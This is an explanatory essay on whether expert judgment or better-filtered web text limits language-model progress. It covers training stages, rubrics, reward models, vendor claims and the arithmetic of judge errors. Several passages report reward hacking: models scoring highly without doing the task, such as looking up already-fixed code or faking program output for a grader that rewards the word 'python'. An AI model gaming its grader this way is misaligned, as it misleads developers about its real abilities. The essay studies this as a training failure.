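# Expert-Produced and Scraped Training Data: Is Human Judgment the Limiting Input for Capable Models?

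## How scraped and expert-made data enter a model's training

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. Developers give it examples, or scores for its own output, and a training procedure adjusts the billions of internal numbers (the weights) that determine what it produces next. Most of the examples are scraped data, which is text, code and other material that people made for other purposes and companies collect in bulk from the public internet. Developers also add data made specifically for training. A growing part of this is expert-produced data, which consists of answers, gradings, tests and tasks that doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists create in their own subjects.

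Researchers and companies disagree about which input now limits models, meaning the one where a small increase would raise capability most for its cost, while more of the others would add little. Some say it is people who can tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. Others say it is better-filtered web text, automatic checking backed by a lot of computing power, or AI systems that write and judge their own training data. Scraped and expert-produced data enter training at different stages and serve different purposes, so this section describes the stages first.

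### Pre-training

Developers begin with pre-training. They split a very large corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The corpus comes mostly from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, as a broad range of internet data.

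At each position, the training procedure takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes −log p. This number, the loss, is near zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the total loss over the corpus. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many styles of writing.

The loss formula has no term for truth. In an invented example, a corpus contains the words "for a cold, antibiotics will" a thousand times, followed by "not" 600 times and "help" 400 times. The loss is lowest when the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "help" 0.4. If the myth were more common, the model would favour it. Context helps because the model also learns that the correct continuation is more likely in a passage that reads like a medical textbook, but it learns this as a pattern in how textbooks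 continue. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the resulting failure as a reliance on high-frequency shortcuts, where a common pattern in the corpus displaces the reasoning the question requires.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the pre-training objective leads to errors even when the corpus contains none, except in models that always answer "I don't know" or only recite the corpus. Part of the reason is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

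### Supervised fine-tuning

At this point, a model continues documents, which is different from answering questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list in a short piece of code, and it produced four multiple-choice options, presumably because such questions on the web often come from exams. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same token-by-token loss as before but on a small, chosen set.

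The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made from GPT-3 in this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote demonstrations of the behaviour it wanted. The demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and the rest from customers. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Demonstrations largely teach a model the form and tone of a good answer and how much to include. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) points out that imitation can carry over the quirks of whoever wrote the answers and can encourage memorisation. A single target answer also combines several qualities, and the model has no way to tell which parts made it safe or correct and which were incidental.

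### Preference data and the reward model

For the next stage OpenAI's contractors compared answers that the model had written. Each contractor ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Records of this kind are preference data. From about 33,000 prompts' worth of them the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer w to answer l, its loss is

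−log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores correspond to even odds that a person would prefer w; a lead of two points corresponds to about 88%. So the reward model learns to predict a judge's choice.

Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses that prediction to train the model. InstructGPT generated answers to some 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and RL made the higher-scoring ones more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model kept InstructGPT from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

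InstructGPT's results suggest that a small amount of human data can improve a model a lot. Contractors preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the large version of InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

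OpenAI chose these contractors, who were not experts, for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful text. It generally told them to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group that had produced no training data agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so most of the disagreement never showed up in the data.

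Agreement also does not establish that an answer is right, since two judges can both accept a plausible wrong answer if neither knows enough to reject it. InstructGPT's clearest gain in accuracy fits that reading. The rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21% on tasks such as summarising a given text, where anyone can catch an invention by checking the text. InstructGPT also hedged when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replying that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this, because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors' preference for hedging would then have passed through the reward model to the final model.

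### Reinforcement learning with a grader

Developers can also score a model's attempts without first training a separate model of human preferences. They need a task, with a prompt and a grader, and often an RL environment, which is the simulated setting and tools the model uses. The grader may be a person, a program, or another model that applies a rubric, a written list of usually weighted criteria. A score is a verifiable reward when a program computes it without human judgment, by matching an answer or running a test.

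Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe some typical cases. In one, the environment is a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. In another, the environment is a copy of Excel, the task is to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Mathematics and code came first, with OpenAI's o1 and then models such as DeepSeek-R1, because answers in those fields are easy to check. Office work in business software is now a major growth area.

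Scoring a model's own attempts provides information that scraped text cannot. During pre-training, the model always continues a passage that somebody else wrote. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), the model therefore practises on flawless context and gets no corrective feedback on its own wrong tokens, so in use an early mistake can set off a chain of others. Scraped text also records what people wrote, so it hardly ever contains a sentence that this particular model rates as likely, with a label saying it is false. A low score on a reinforcement learning attempt provides that label for the errors the model is actually prone to make.

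Reinforcement learning (RL), however, gives the model little information per attempt. A demonstration 300 tokens long provides 300 targets, while an attempt of the same length may earn a single number. One common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), works around this by having the model try the same task several times and comparing each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. This kind of RL thus depends heavily on pre-training and fine-tuning to make the model capable of sometimes getting the right answer.

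It also depends on the grader. Several interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up later versions of a software project that already contain the fix. Even a sound test may miss part of what matters. One researcher remarked that many solutions pass a set of unit tests, but some of them are better engineered than others.

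In practice the stages overlap. Labs reuse successful attempts from RL as examples for models to imitate in supervised training. Supervised training also remains the practical choice where good attempts are easy to obtain but a reliable grader is not.

### What experts make

Professional knowledge can enter at any stage after pre-training, and it takes several forms.

| Form | What the expert supplies | Where it usually enters |
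|---|---|---|
| Worked demonstration | A full answer, or a record of each step in doing a job | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Comparison | A verdict on which of two or more outputs is better | Reward model |
| Reference answer | The correct result, for a grader to compare attempts with | RL; also fine-tuning |
| Rubric | Criteria for a good answer, usually with points | RL |
| Test | A check that an attempt passes or fails | RL |
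| RL task | A prompt and a grader, often with simulated software | RL; successful attempts can feed fine-tuning |

Intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier handle much of this work. According to the news site Bianet, their contractors write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. Experts sometimes start from existing material. Reference answers can also be used well outside mathematics. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, lists them alongside model judges as a source of reward for questions that no program can check.

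Some forms of expert data provide much more training signal per hour of an expert's time than others. A demonstration shows one good answer to one question, while a rubric or a test can score any number of attempts at its question, including attempts by models that did not exist when the expert wrote it. A mistake in the rubric or test can affect just as many attempts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) turns the judgments of a small group of specialists into a rubric for document search in fields such as finance, and warns that any blind spot in those judgments can spread into the system it trains.

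### A physician's rubric, from the case to the weights

*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN article by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works with Mercor. Chiao bases her questions for the model on real scenarios from her decades in primary and emergency care. Some are written from the patient's perspective, such as whether a child with a cough or fever needs a doctor, and others use the medical jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts consult colleagues in their field, write a rubric, and use it to grade the model's responses. Chiao says that some responses contain things she would not have thought of. She steps in when a response seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

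Ahmadi and colleagues print a specimen of such a rubric. The question is what to do if someone has chest pain, and the points, as the specimen evidently intends them, are these:

- advises immediate emergency evaluation: 2
- mentions calling emergency services: 2
- mentions warning signs that make the case more urgent: 1
- gives unsafe instructions about medication: −2

Suppose the model makes four attempts (the attempts and their scores are invented). The first covers all three good points and scores 5. The second sends the patient to emergency care and says to call an ambulance, but adds a dangerous dose of a drug, and scores 2. The third lists the warning signs and suggests an appointment next week, and scores 1. The fourth offers reassurance and scores 0. The average is 2, so the attempts differ from it by +3, 0, −1 and −2. GRPO rescales these differences and changes the model's weights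 to make the token choices in the first attempt more probable and those in the third and fourth less probable. Over thousands of questions, the model shifts towards answers that send people with chest pain to hospital, without being shown any example answers to copy.

The last criterion in the printed example rubric reads "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" but has a weight of minus two. Since the score adds up the weights of the criteria an answer satisfies, a grader that applied this one literally would deduct points from a careful answer but not from a dangerous one. The rubric is only an illustration, but this one-word error would have reversed what it was meant to teach.

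OpenAI's GPT-4o, not physicians, wrote the rubrics in that experiment. The questions and their criteria came from the medical dataset of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which has about 20,000 prompts. Ahmadi and colleagues kept the questions about the heart and used them to train a model with 14 billion weights, while a large model judged whether each criterion was met. Human expertise came in mainly through the test, which used 500 heart-related conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by 262 physicians. Accuracy rose from 0.362 before any of this training to 0.502 after it, close to the 0.508 of a much larger model. The training included a supervised stage before the RL, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the rubric scores. An independent clinician judged 61% of the answers clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe.

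*ClinAlign* (2026) measured more directly what physicians add to a rubric. It ran RL on medical questions, first with rubrics drafted by a model and then with versions edited by doctors. The drafts brought strong gains, but the doctors' versions did better, most of all on HealthBench, and made advice on when to seek urgent care more consistent. They also had fewer vague items that the model could exploit. However, rubrics that a model generated from general principles, which the researchers had distilled, matched the doctors' versions on the same 7,034 questions. Doctors may therefore need to supply some of their contribution only once. This matters because physicians give a rubric strong clinical grounding but are costly to involve in every question, as *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) observes.

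### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides developers' data shortages into three kinds, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means having too little of a kind of data developers already use. Public text is the standard example. Fortune (2024) reported a projection by Epoch AI that technology companies would use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032, and willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* estimates the useful stock at only about 300 trillion tokens. Such forecasts estimate when the supply will run out, but not how much a model would lose as a result, which depends on what else developers can train it on.

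When there is a shortage of quality, the data contain examples of the right skill, but the examples are mostly poor. A corpus may have many attempts at difficult mathematics problems but few careful step-by-step solutions of the kind an expert would write. Experts can supply those solutions, and filtering out the poor attempts also raises the average quality. Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data together already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs.

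Coverage means whether a skill is in the data at all. Finished financial models in Excel are fairly easy to collect, but they do not show the steps an analyst took to build them. Collecting more spreadsheets, or cleaner ones, will not fill that gap. Somebody has to record the work or build a task in which an AI model can attempt it and get a score. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

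Even an expert can find it hard to fill a gap in coverage. Chiao described to CNN a gut feeling that comes from sitting with a patient and seeing something beyond the history and lab values. That feeling is unlikely to be recorded on web pages, and it is not obvious how she would put it in a rubric.

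## The view that expert judgment is the limiting input

Chiao's gut feeling about a patient is an example of knowledge that an expert uses but may never have written down. Some AI researchers, and several companies that sell expert-produced data, think models now lack this kind of knowledge more than anything else, along with people who can apply it to a model's output. Put together, their essays and talks make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

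1. The web holds finished products and few records of how people made them. For this to matter, the missing steps must be ones that a model needs and cannot work out from the finished product.
2. To improve further, a model needs a signal that separates correct outputs from plausible wrong ones. This assumes that plausible wrong answers are common enough to do damage and that the model cannot pick them out by itself.
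3. As models improve, fewer people can supply that signal. For this to be true, a model's remaining mistakes must become harder to spot faster than people, with whatever tools they have, become better at spotting them.
4. So the time of these people limits progress. This follows only if no program or model can do the same job, and if money spent on expert time would raise capability more than the same money spent on computing power or better-filtered web text.

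The conclusion is harder to support than the premises. Training a model also takes electricity, but a developer that already has enough gains nothing from more. Expert time could likewise be necessary without being the limiting input.

### Mechanize's case for specialists

Mechanize is a start-up that builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that this now depends on specialists. They use "sweatshop data" to mean the simple labelling and writing that low-paid workers did in bulk, which they think was enough while models were learning the basics. By July 2025, in their view, models had mastered the basics but struggled with long jobs such as managing a large software project. They think only specialists can teach a model to do these jobs, and write of them: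 "Their tacit knowledge, skills, and experience are now the bottleneck to further AI progress." Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

Their main reason is that simple rewards don't capture much of what makes work good. An infrastructure engineer has to build systems that keep running when a part fails, grow with demand and resist attack. Developers had rewarded coding models mainly for passing simple test cases, and Besiroglu and colleagues blame this for code that passes its tests but falls short of those standards. Law is harder, since no simple script can score whether a model argues well, puts its arguments in context and would win in court. They conclude that until models can learn from real-world trial and error, as people do, people will have to build simulations that reward skilled work accurately. They want full-time specialists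 to do this because they think even highly skilled occasional contractors lack the sustained context the work needs.

They also compare two older systems, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training but could only play the board game Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to the training data. This is good evidence that data determines what a model learns to do. However, GPT-3 learned from scraped text that nobody had hired experts to write, so the comparison supports crediting the web at least as strongly as it supports crediting experts.

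The essay is also somewhat unclear about what is scarce. It calls expertise the bottleneck in one place and good RL environments in another, and it ends by advertising for software engineers. Building an environment takes both professional knowledge and a lot of engineering, so a shortage of good environments could result from a shortage of either.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain why a developer with plenty of computing power would still want expensive tasks. They treat data and compute as complements, so a developer who spends heavily on one and neglects the other wastes most of the money. They assume that a model attempts each task 64 times in a training run and that developers use the task in five runs, so a badly designed task would spoil 320 attempts. They predicted that within about a year developers would prefer fewer, carefully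 made tasks to many cheap ones.

If this is right, developers should raise spending on tasks and compute together. But it also means that neither input stays the limiting one for long, because a developer that has caught up on tasks will be short of compute again.

### DePue's case for coverage

Will DePue wrote *A Stargate for Data* (2026) as someone close to the buyers of data. He has returned to OpenAI after a long break, according to a press report summarised in Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team*. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI, because people spent decades putting books, discussions and code online for their own reasons. Where models do badly, he says, the web almost always has little useful data, because the relevant data is private, expensive, not digitised or non-existent.

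His boldest claim is that models would "surely" be as good at accounting, many medical tasks and legal advice as at software engineering if developers had "the same pretraining & RL coverage" for these fields as for code. If he is right, models lag in these fields because data is missing, not because the work is inherently harder to learn.

But code also differs from these fields in that a developer can run a program and see whether it works, while a legal opinion may go untested for years. DePue counts RL tasks as part of coverage, so he could reply that the missing data includes tasks with good graders. But "coverage" would then include the means of checking an answer, and we couldn't tell from his comparison whether law lacks text, tasks or an easy way to grade them.

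Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* (2026), the transcript of a talk by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, offers some evidence for DePue's view. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an openly available model, on 1,800 of Mercor's own tasks, which use simulated offices with files, messages and software. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, though it still failed most of the time. Such a large rise from so few tasks suggests that the model had previously had too little relevant practice. But Foody reported no comparison with tasks made without experts, so the result does not show that experts were needed to make the tasks.

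Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* fits the claim less neatly. It counts the occupations in each field whose work appears in a set of 29 AI benchmarks:

| Field | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Healthcare has the gap DePue would expect, but law and business are not far behind computing. These figures are only a rough guide to what models have learned from, because benchmarks are tests, not training data. But they suggest that developers and their suppliers have already given legal and financial work considerable attention.

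DePue's remedy also differs from Mechanize's. He says experts already supply a large fraction of hard RL tasks, and he expects them to make more and more data. But he also wants AI developers to license private archives, buy companies for their data, and persuade important firms to stop deleting their records. A law firm's archive of drafts, comments and final contracts would show a model how lawyers revise their work, without anyone hiring a lawyer to judge the model. His essay therefore supports the premise about what the web leaves out much more than the claim that expert judgment is scarce.

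He admits that models may one day learn from far less data. A person can learn a subject from one textbook, he notes, while a model might need the equivalent of hundreds. But he argues that even a perfectly efficient learner cannot learn something that nobody recorded. One reader replied to the essay that a model could learn on the job, inside the company that owns the data. Such a model would still depend on what experts know, but would learn it from their ordinary work instead of from hours that a developer pays for. Another reader suggested generating new data by simulating physical and biological systems, but conceded that this fails where scientists do not yet understand a system well enough to model it.

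DePue also expects data to become more valuable as models improve. He thinks a dataset that raises performance by only 1% may be worth a great deal if that 1% is the last part of a job that a system could not yet do. This gives developers a reason to keep paying for obscure expert knowledge, but a small improvement can be worth a lot of money without making the model much more capable.

### The companies that sell expert data

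AfterQuery's *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training* contains the fullest version of the argument. AfterQuery, which sells expert data, gives the example of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project's history shows what code the engineers added, but not the three hours one of them spent looking for a bug or the two explanations that turned out to be wrong. Medical charts similarly record a diagnosis but leave out the alternatives the doctor considered and rejected. AfterQuery concludes that training data for expert work must come from experts, because they are "the only ones who can tell correct outputs from plausible-looking wrong ...".

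The view that expert judgment is the limiting input finds support in DeepSeek-R1. RL made the model much better than its predecessor at mathematics but hardly better at software engineering. AfterQuery argues that this is because a script can check a mathematical answer, while a software task needs tests written by someone who knows what the program should do. But DeepSeek said it had not applied large-scale RL extensively to software tasks, so the weak result shows the effect of doing little of this training and doesn't establish who has to write the tests.

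Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains". He compares a model that judges its own slide deck to a student grading their own homework, because a model that could reliably see its mistakes would make fewer of them. He says a leading model that writes a rubric for its own errors might get half the criteria wrong, which is too much noise for training. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding tasks, and cyber defence, where one AI agent can attack a system while another defends it. He also excepts weaker models, which can learn from tasks a stronger model creates. The exceptions for mathematics and code are substantial, because RL of this kind began in those domains.

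The venture capital firm Norwest likewise names "high-fidelity human expertise" as the bottleneck in building RL environments. All these claims come from interested parties. Mercor, AfterQuery and Mechanize sell what they call scarce, and the AfterQuery essay appears under a banner announcing the company's latest funding and revenue. Sellers see a lot of this work first-hand and may be right, but their word alone is weak evidence for a conclusion that would increase demand for their products.

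### Whether a model can work out the missing steps

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) independently support the premise about the web in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, which describes web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. To test whether a model could reconstruct that process, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that mathematical web pages left implicit. They then continued pre-training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the pages with these additions.

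The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It scored 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text, and 19.4% after training on pages that GPT-4o-mini had only paraphrased step by step. In another experiment, the small model wrote the missing thoughts itself, trained on them, and improved over at least three rounds.

So a model can recover at least some of the missing steps in mathematics without an expert's help. This may be harder in other fields. Each line of a derivation follows from earlier ones, so the model can reason from those, but a finished bug fix doesn't show which explanations the engineer ruled out. A model could invent a plausible search for the bug, but someone or something would still have to judge whether that search made sense.

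AfterQuery cites another result that fits poorly with this premise. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about knowledge that virologists pick up in lab meetings and at the bench rather than from textbooks. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while virologists with doctorates scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. AfterQuery compares this with a study in which novices with access to AI models did no better at real laboratory work than novices with only the internet, and concludes that knowing about a skill is different from having it. That is a fair point about hands-on laboratory work. But o3 had acquired a good deal of supposedly unwritten knowledge, either because more of it is in text than the premise implies or because OpenAI had added data that supplied it.

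### How a judge's errors build up

An example with invented numbers illustrates the premise about plausible wrong answers. A model answers a set of hard questions, and 5% of its answers are correct, 20% are plausible but wrong, and 75% are obviously wrong. A judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the model is retrained on the accepted ones. The retrained model then gives the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as its new training set. Each kind's new share is its old share multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, rescaled so that the three shares add up to 100%.

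Out of 100 answers, 5 are correct, 20 are plausible but wrong, and 75 are obviously wrong. A lay judge who accepts 90% of the correct answers, 90% of the plausible wrong ones and none of the obviously wrong ones keeps 4.5 correct and 18 wrong, so 20% of the new training set is correct. Further rounds remove a tenth of each, so the share stays at 20%. An expert who accepts only 10% of the plausible wrong answers, and otherwise judges the same way, keeps 4.5 correct and 2 wrong. This makes 69% of the set correct, and a second round raises the share to 95%. A slightly discerning judge who accepts 80% of the plausible wrong answers gets 22% correct after the first round.

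| Correct answers after | Lay judge | Slightly discerning judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 round | 20% | 22% | 69% |
| 2 rounds | 20% | 24% | 95% |
| 12 rounds | 20% | 51% | over 99.9% |

Once the obviously wrong answers are gone, progress depends on how often the judge accepts correct answers relative to plausible wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer against a plausible wrong one start at 5 to 20, and each round multiplies them by the ratio of these two acceptance rates. The ratio is 9 for the expert, 1.125 for the slightly discerning judge and 1 for the lay judge. Even a slight ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart is therefore enough eventually, but the slightly discerning judge needs 37 rounds to bring the model to 95% correct. A judge who slightly prefers plausible wrong answers, accepting 90% of them and 80% of the correct ones, makes the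 model worse in every round after the first. After 12 rounds, only about 6% of its answers are correct.

Now suppose the expert is careless and reverses one verdict in five at random. She lets some obviously wrong answers through, and the model needs five rounds instead of two to pass 95%. On the first batch of answers, her verdicts are right 78.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the lay judge. The lay judge does well there because most of the answers are obviously wrong. In the second batch, no answers are obviously wrong, and the lay judge is right only 26% of the time.

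A developer can make up for a judge's random errors by using more compute for extra rounds of training. But if a judge makes a systematic error, accepting some kind of wrong answer as readily as a correct one, further training with that judge will not remove it. A developer who only measured each judge's accuracy on the first batch would have hired the judge with systematic errors.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a more general result of this kind. In their set-up, a user picks one of several outputs, and the next model trains on the picks. When the user chooses from a very large number, the probability p(x) of an output x changes to

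p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's outputs)

where r(x) measures how much the user likes x. This is again a multiplication followed by rescaling. If the model trains on nothing but the picks, it ends up producing only what the user rates highest among the outputs that the original model could already produce. The lay judge in the example rates correct and plausible wrong answers equally, so they keep their original ratio of 1 to 4. The theorem also implies a limit on any judge, however expert. If the original model never gives a correct answer, selection cannot create one, and the model has to learn it from somewhere else, such as a demonstration.

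### Evidence from reinforcement learning

RL uses scores differently from a simple filter, but a similar calculation applies. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. If errors are random, the useful signal shrinks in proportion to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

J is a correct answer's chance of being rewarded minus a wrong answer's chance. RL methods such as GRPO compare attempts with one another, so they learn from this difference. For the lay judge, J is 0.71 on the first batch, which looks fairly good, and zero after that.

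Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with about 76% when the rewards were right. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4. With a fixed amount of training, random errors can also lower the final accuracy. It is therefore reasonable to assume that more compute can make up for random error only when the model is stable and the developer can train for longer.

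Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and added faults to the grader.

In one run the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, much as a judge fooled by plausible answers would. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving. In another run the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that its final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even when the grader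 accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

Systematically rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and performed about as well as it did with a sound grader. So systematic error does harm mainly when a judge accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce. These graders were programs with simple, consistent faults. A human judge's mistakes may be less regular, and Gupta and Joshi note that the model did not exploit a fault that rewarded it only half the time.

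### What the example leaves out

The most important simplification is that the example has a fixed set of errors, whereas a real model learns to make new ones that its judge accepts. This can happen even when the judge is an expert. Her 10% acceptance rate could mean that she misses a random tenth of the plausible wrong answers, or that she accepts one kind of mistake 90% of the time, as she does correct answers, and rejects all the others. If that kind makes up one in nine of the plausible wrong answers, her average is still 10% and the first round still ends at 69% correct. But the share then stays at 69%, because each further round removes the same proportion of correct and wrong answers. To improve the model further, the developer would need a judge with different blind spots.

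The judges in the example also never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people's preferences gradually change as they see a model's outputs. If each new model trains only on outputs that people selected, small early biases grow until a single kind of output dominates. Adding enough outside reference data in every round prevents this, and the process then reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. Someone has to choose that data well, but a developer who uses it does not have to rely entirely on the judges.

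The example also oversimplifies retraining. A real model may apply what it learned from a correct answer or an accepted mistake to other questions, rather than simply reproduce the mixture it trained on.

Finally, the judge in this calculation could be a program or another model, which would produce the same results as the expert if it accepted 90%, 10% and 0%. The example supports the need for a discerning judge, but more evidence is needed to show that only experts can fill the role.

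### From fewer judges to a limiting input

The claim that fewer people can judge models as they improve rests partly on OpenAI's experience with CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in ChatGPT's code. According to AfterQuery, OpenAI planned to train CriticGPT on bugs that crowdworkers had found, but ChatGPT's code was usually right, and its remaining bugs were so subtle that the workers found too few of them. OpenAI resorted to inserting bugs by hand and having the workers criticise those. The mistakes had clearly become too hard for this group of judges, but they were crowdworkers, so we can infer little from it about when experts will run into the same problem. With CriticGPT, part of the checking also passed from people to a machine.

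Even if only experts can make the hardest judgments, they do not have to make the easier ones. In the invented example, the lay judge could first discard the obviously wrong answers. The expert would then review only 22.5 of every 100 answers and still bring the correct share to 69%. Foody says that an AI assistant makes experts much more efficient at writing tasks and graders, though he insists that the experts remain essential. How scarce expert time is depends on how much of the work developers can hand to non-experts or AI.

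Whether expert judgment is the limiting input also depends on how easily companies can hire experts. Foody reports that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 and that growth was accelerating. A founder of an RL environment company told Barber and Denain that "Finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the difficult parts are managing them and controlling quality. A researcher they interviewed had trouble finding people to oversee the work and wondered how to make sure that contractors were not using language models to do it. These accounts suggest that companies can find people with the right qualifications but struggle to get careful, honest work from a rapidly growing number of them. Some of that difficulty is a shortage of expert judgment, since checking an expert's work often takes another expert. The rest is a management problem that more experts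 alone would not solve.

The conclusion also requires that better expert-made tasks would raise capability a lot. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a sharp jump in capability from better RL environments is unlikely. The argument for such a jump is that RL has so far used poor environments because developers could not find enough good ones quickly. Developers may still need better tasks each year to keep improving models at the present rate. In that case expert work would be necessary for progress, but spending a little more on it might raise capability no more than spending the same amount on compute.

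## The view that better use of scraped data explains most progress

Developers can also improve a model by choosing text from the web more carefully. Some researchers think that this filtering, together with scraping more pages, explains most of the recent progress in pre-training. If so, models improved a lot without much help from paid experts, and developers may still gain more from filtering web text than from hiring experts.

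### An experiment with old and new data

The most direct test is an experiment that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published on Patel's website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (the model's design and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is filtered from a scrape of the whole web.

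Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or a 2025 recipe with 2019 text. They used five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text at each one. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare them by loss, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and the models had been trained on different text.

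The gains are reported as compute multipliers. If a model needs 10^19 operations to reach a certain score with the old corpus and a tenth of that with the new one, the multiplier is 10. Between 2019 and 2025, newer corpora had a multiplier of 12.0, and newer recipes had a multiplier of 3.7.

Multiplying these figures gives 44, but the measured gain from changing both together was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so the two gains overlap. If we count the recipe's 3.7 first, newer data adds a factor of about 4, and if we count the data's 12 first, newer recipes add a factor of only about 1.25. Data contributes more in either order, though the margin is uncertain.

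Patel and Han point out several limits themselves. Small models can't absorb much, so their training data matters a lot, while a large model may learn well from nearly everything. Better recipes also made it possible to train very large models without the training breaking down, and an experiment on small models doesn't measure this benefit.

The benchmarks are a bigger problem for the question of expert knowledge. The Pile, one of the corpora, includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, and it did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han don't find this surprising, since OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Medical papers and legal opinions hardly help on such a test, so it can't measure much of the value of professional knowledge.

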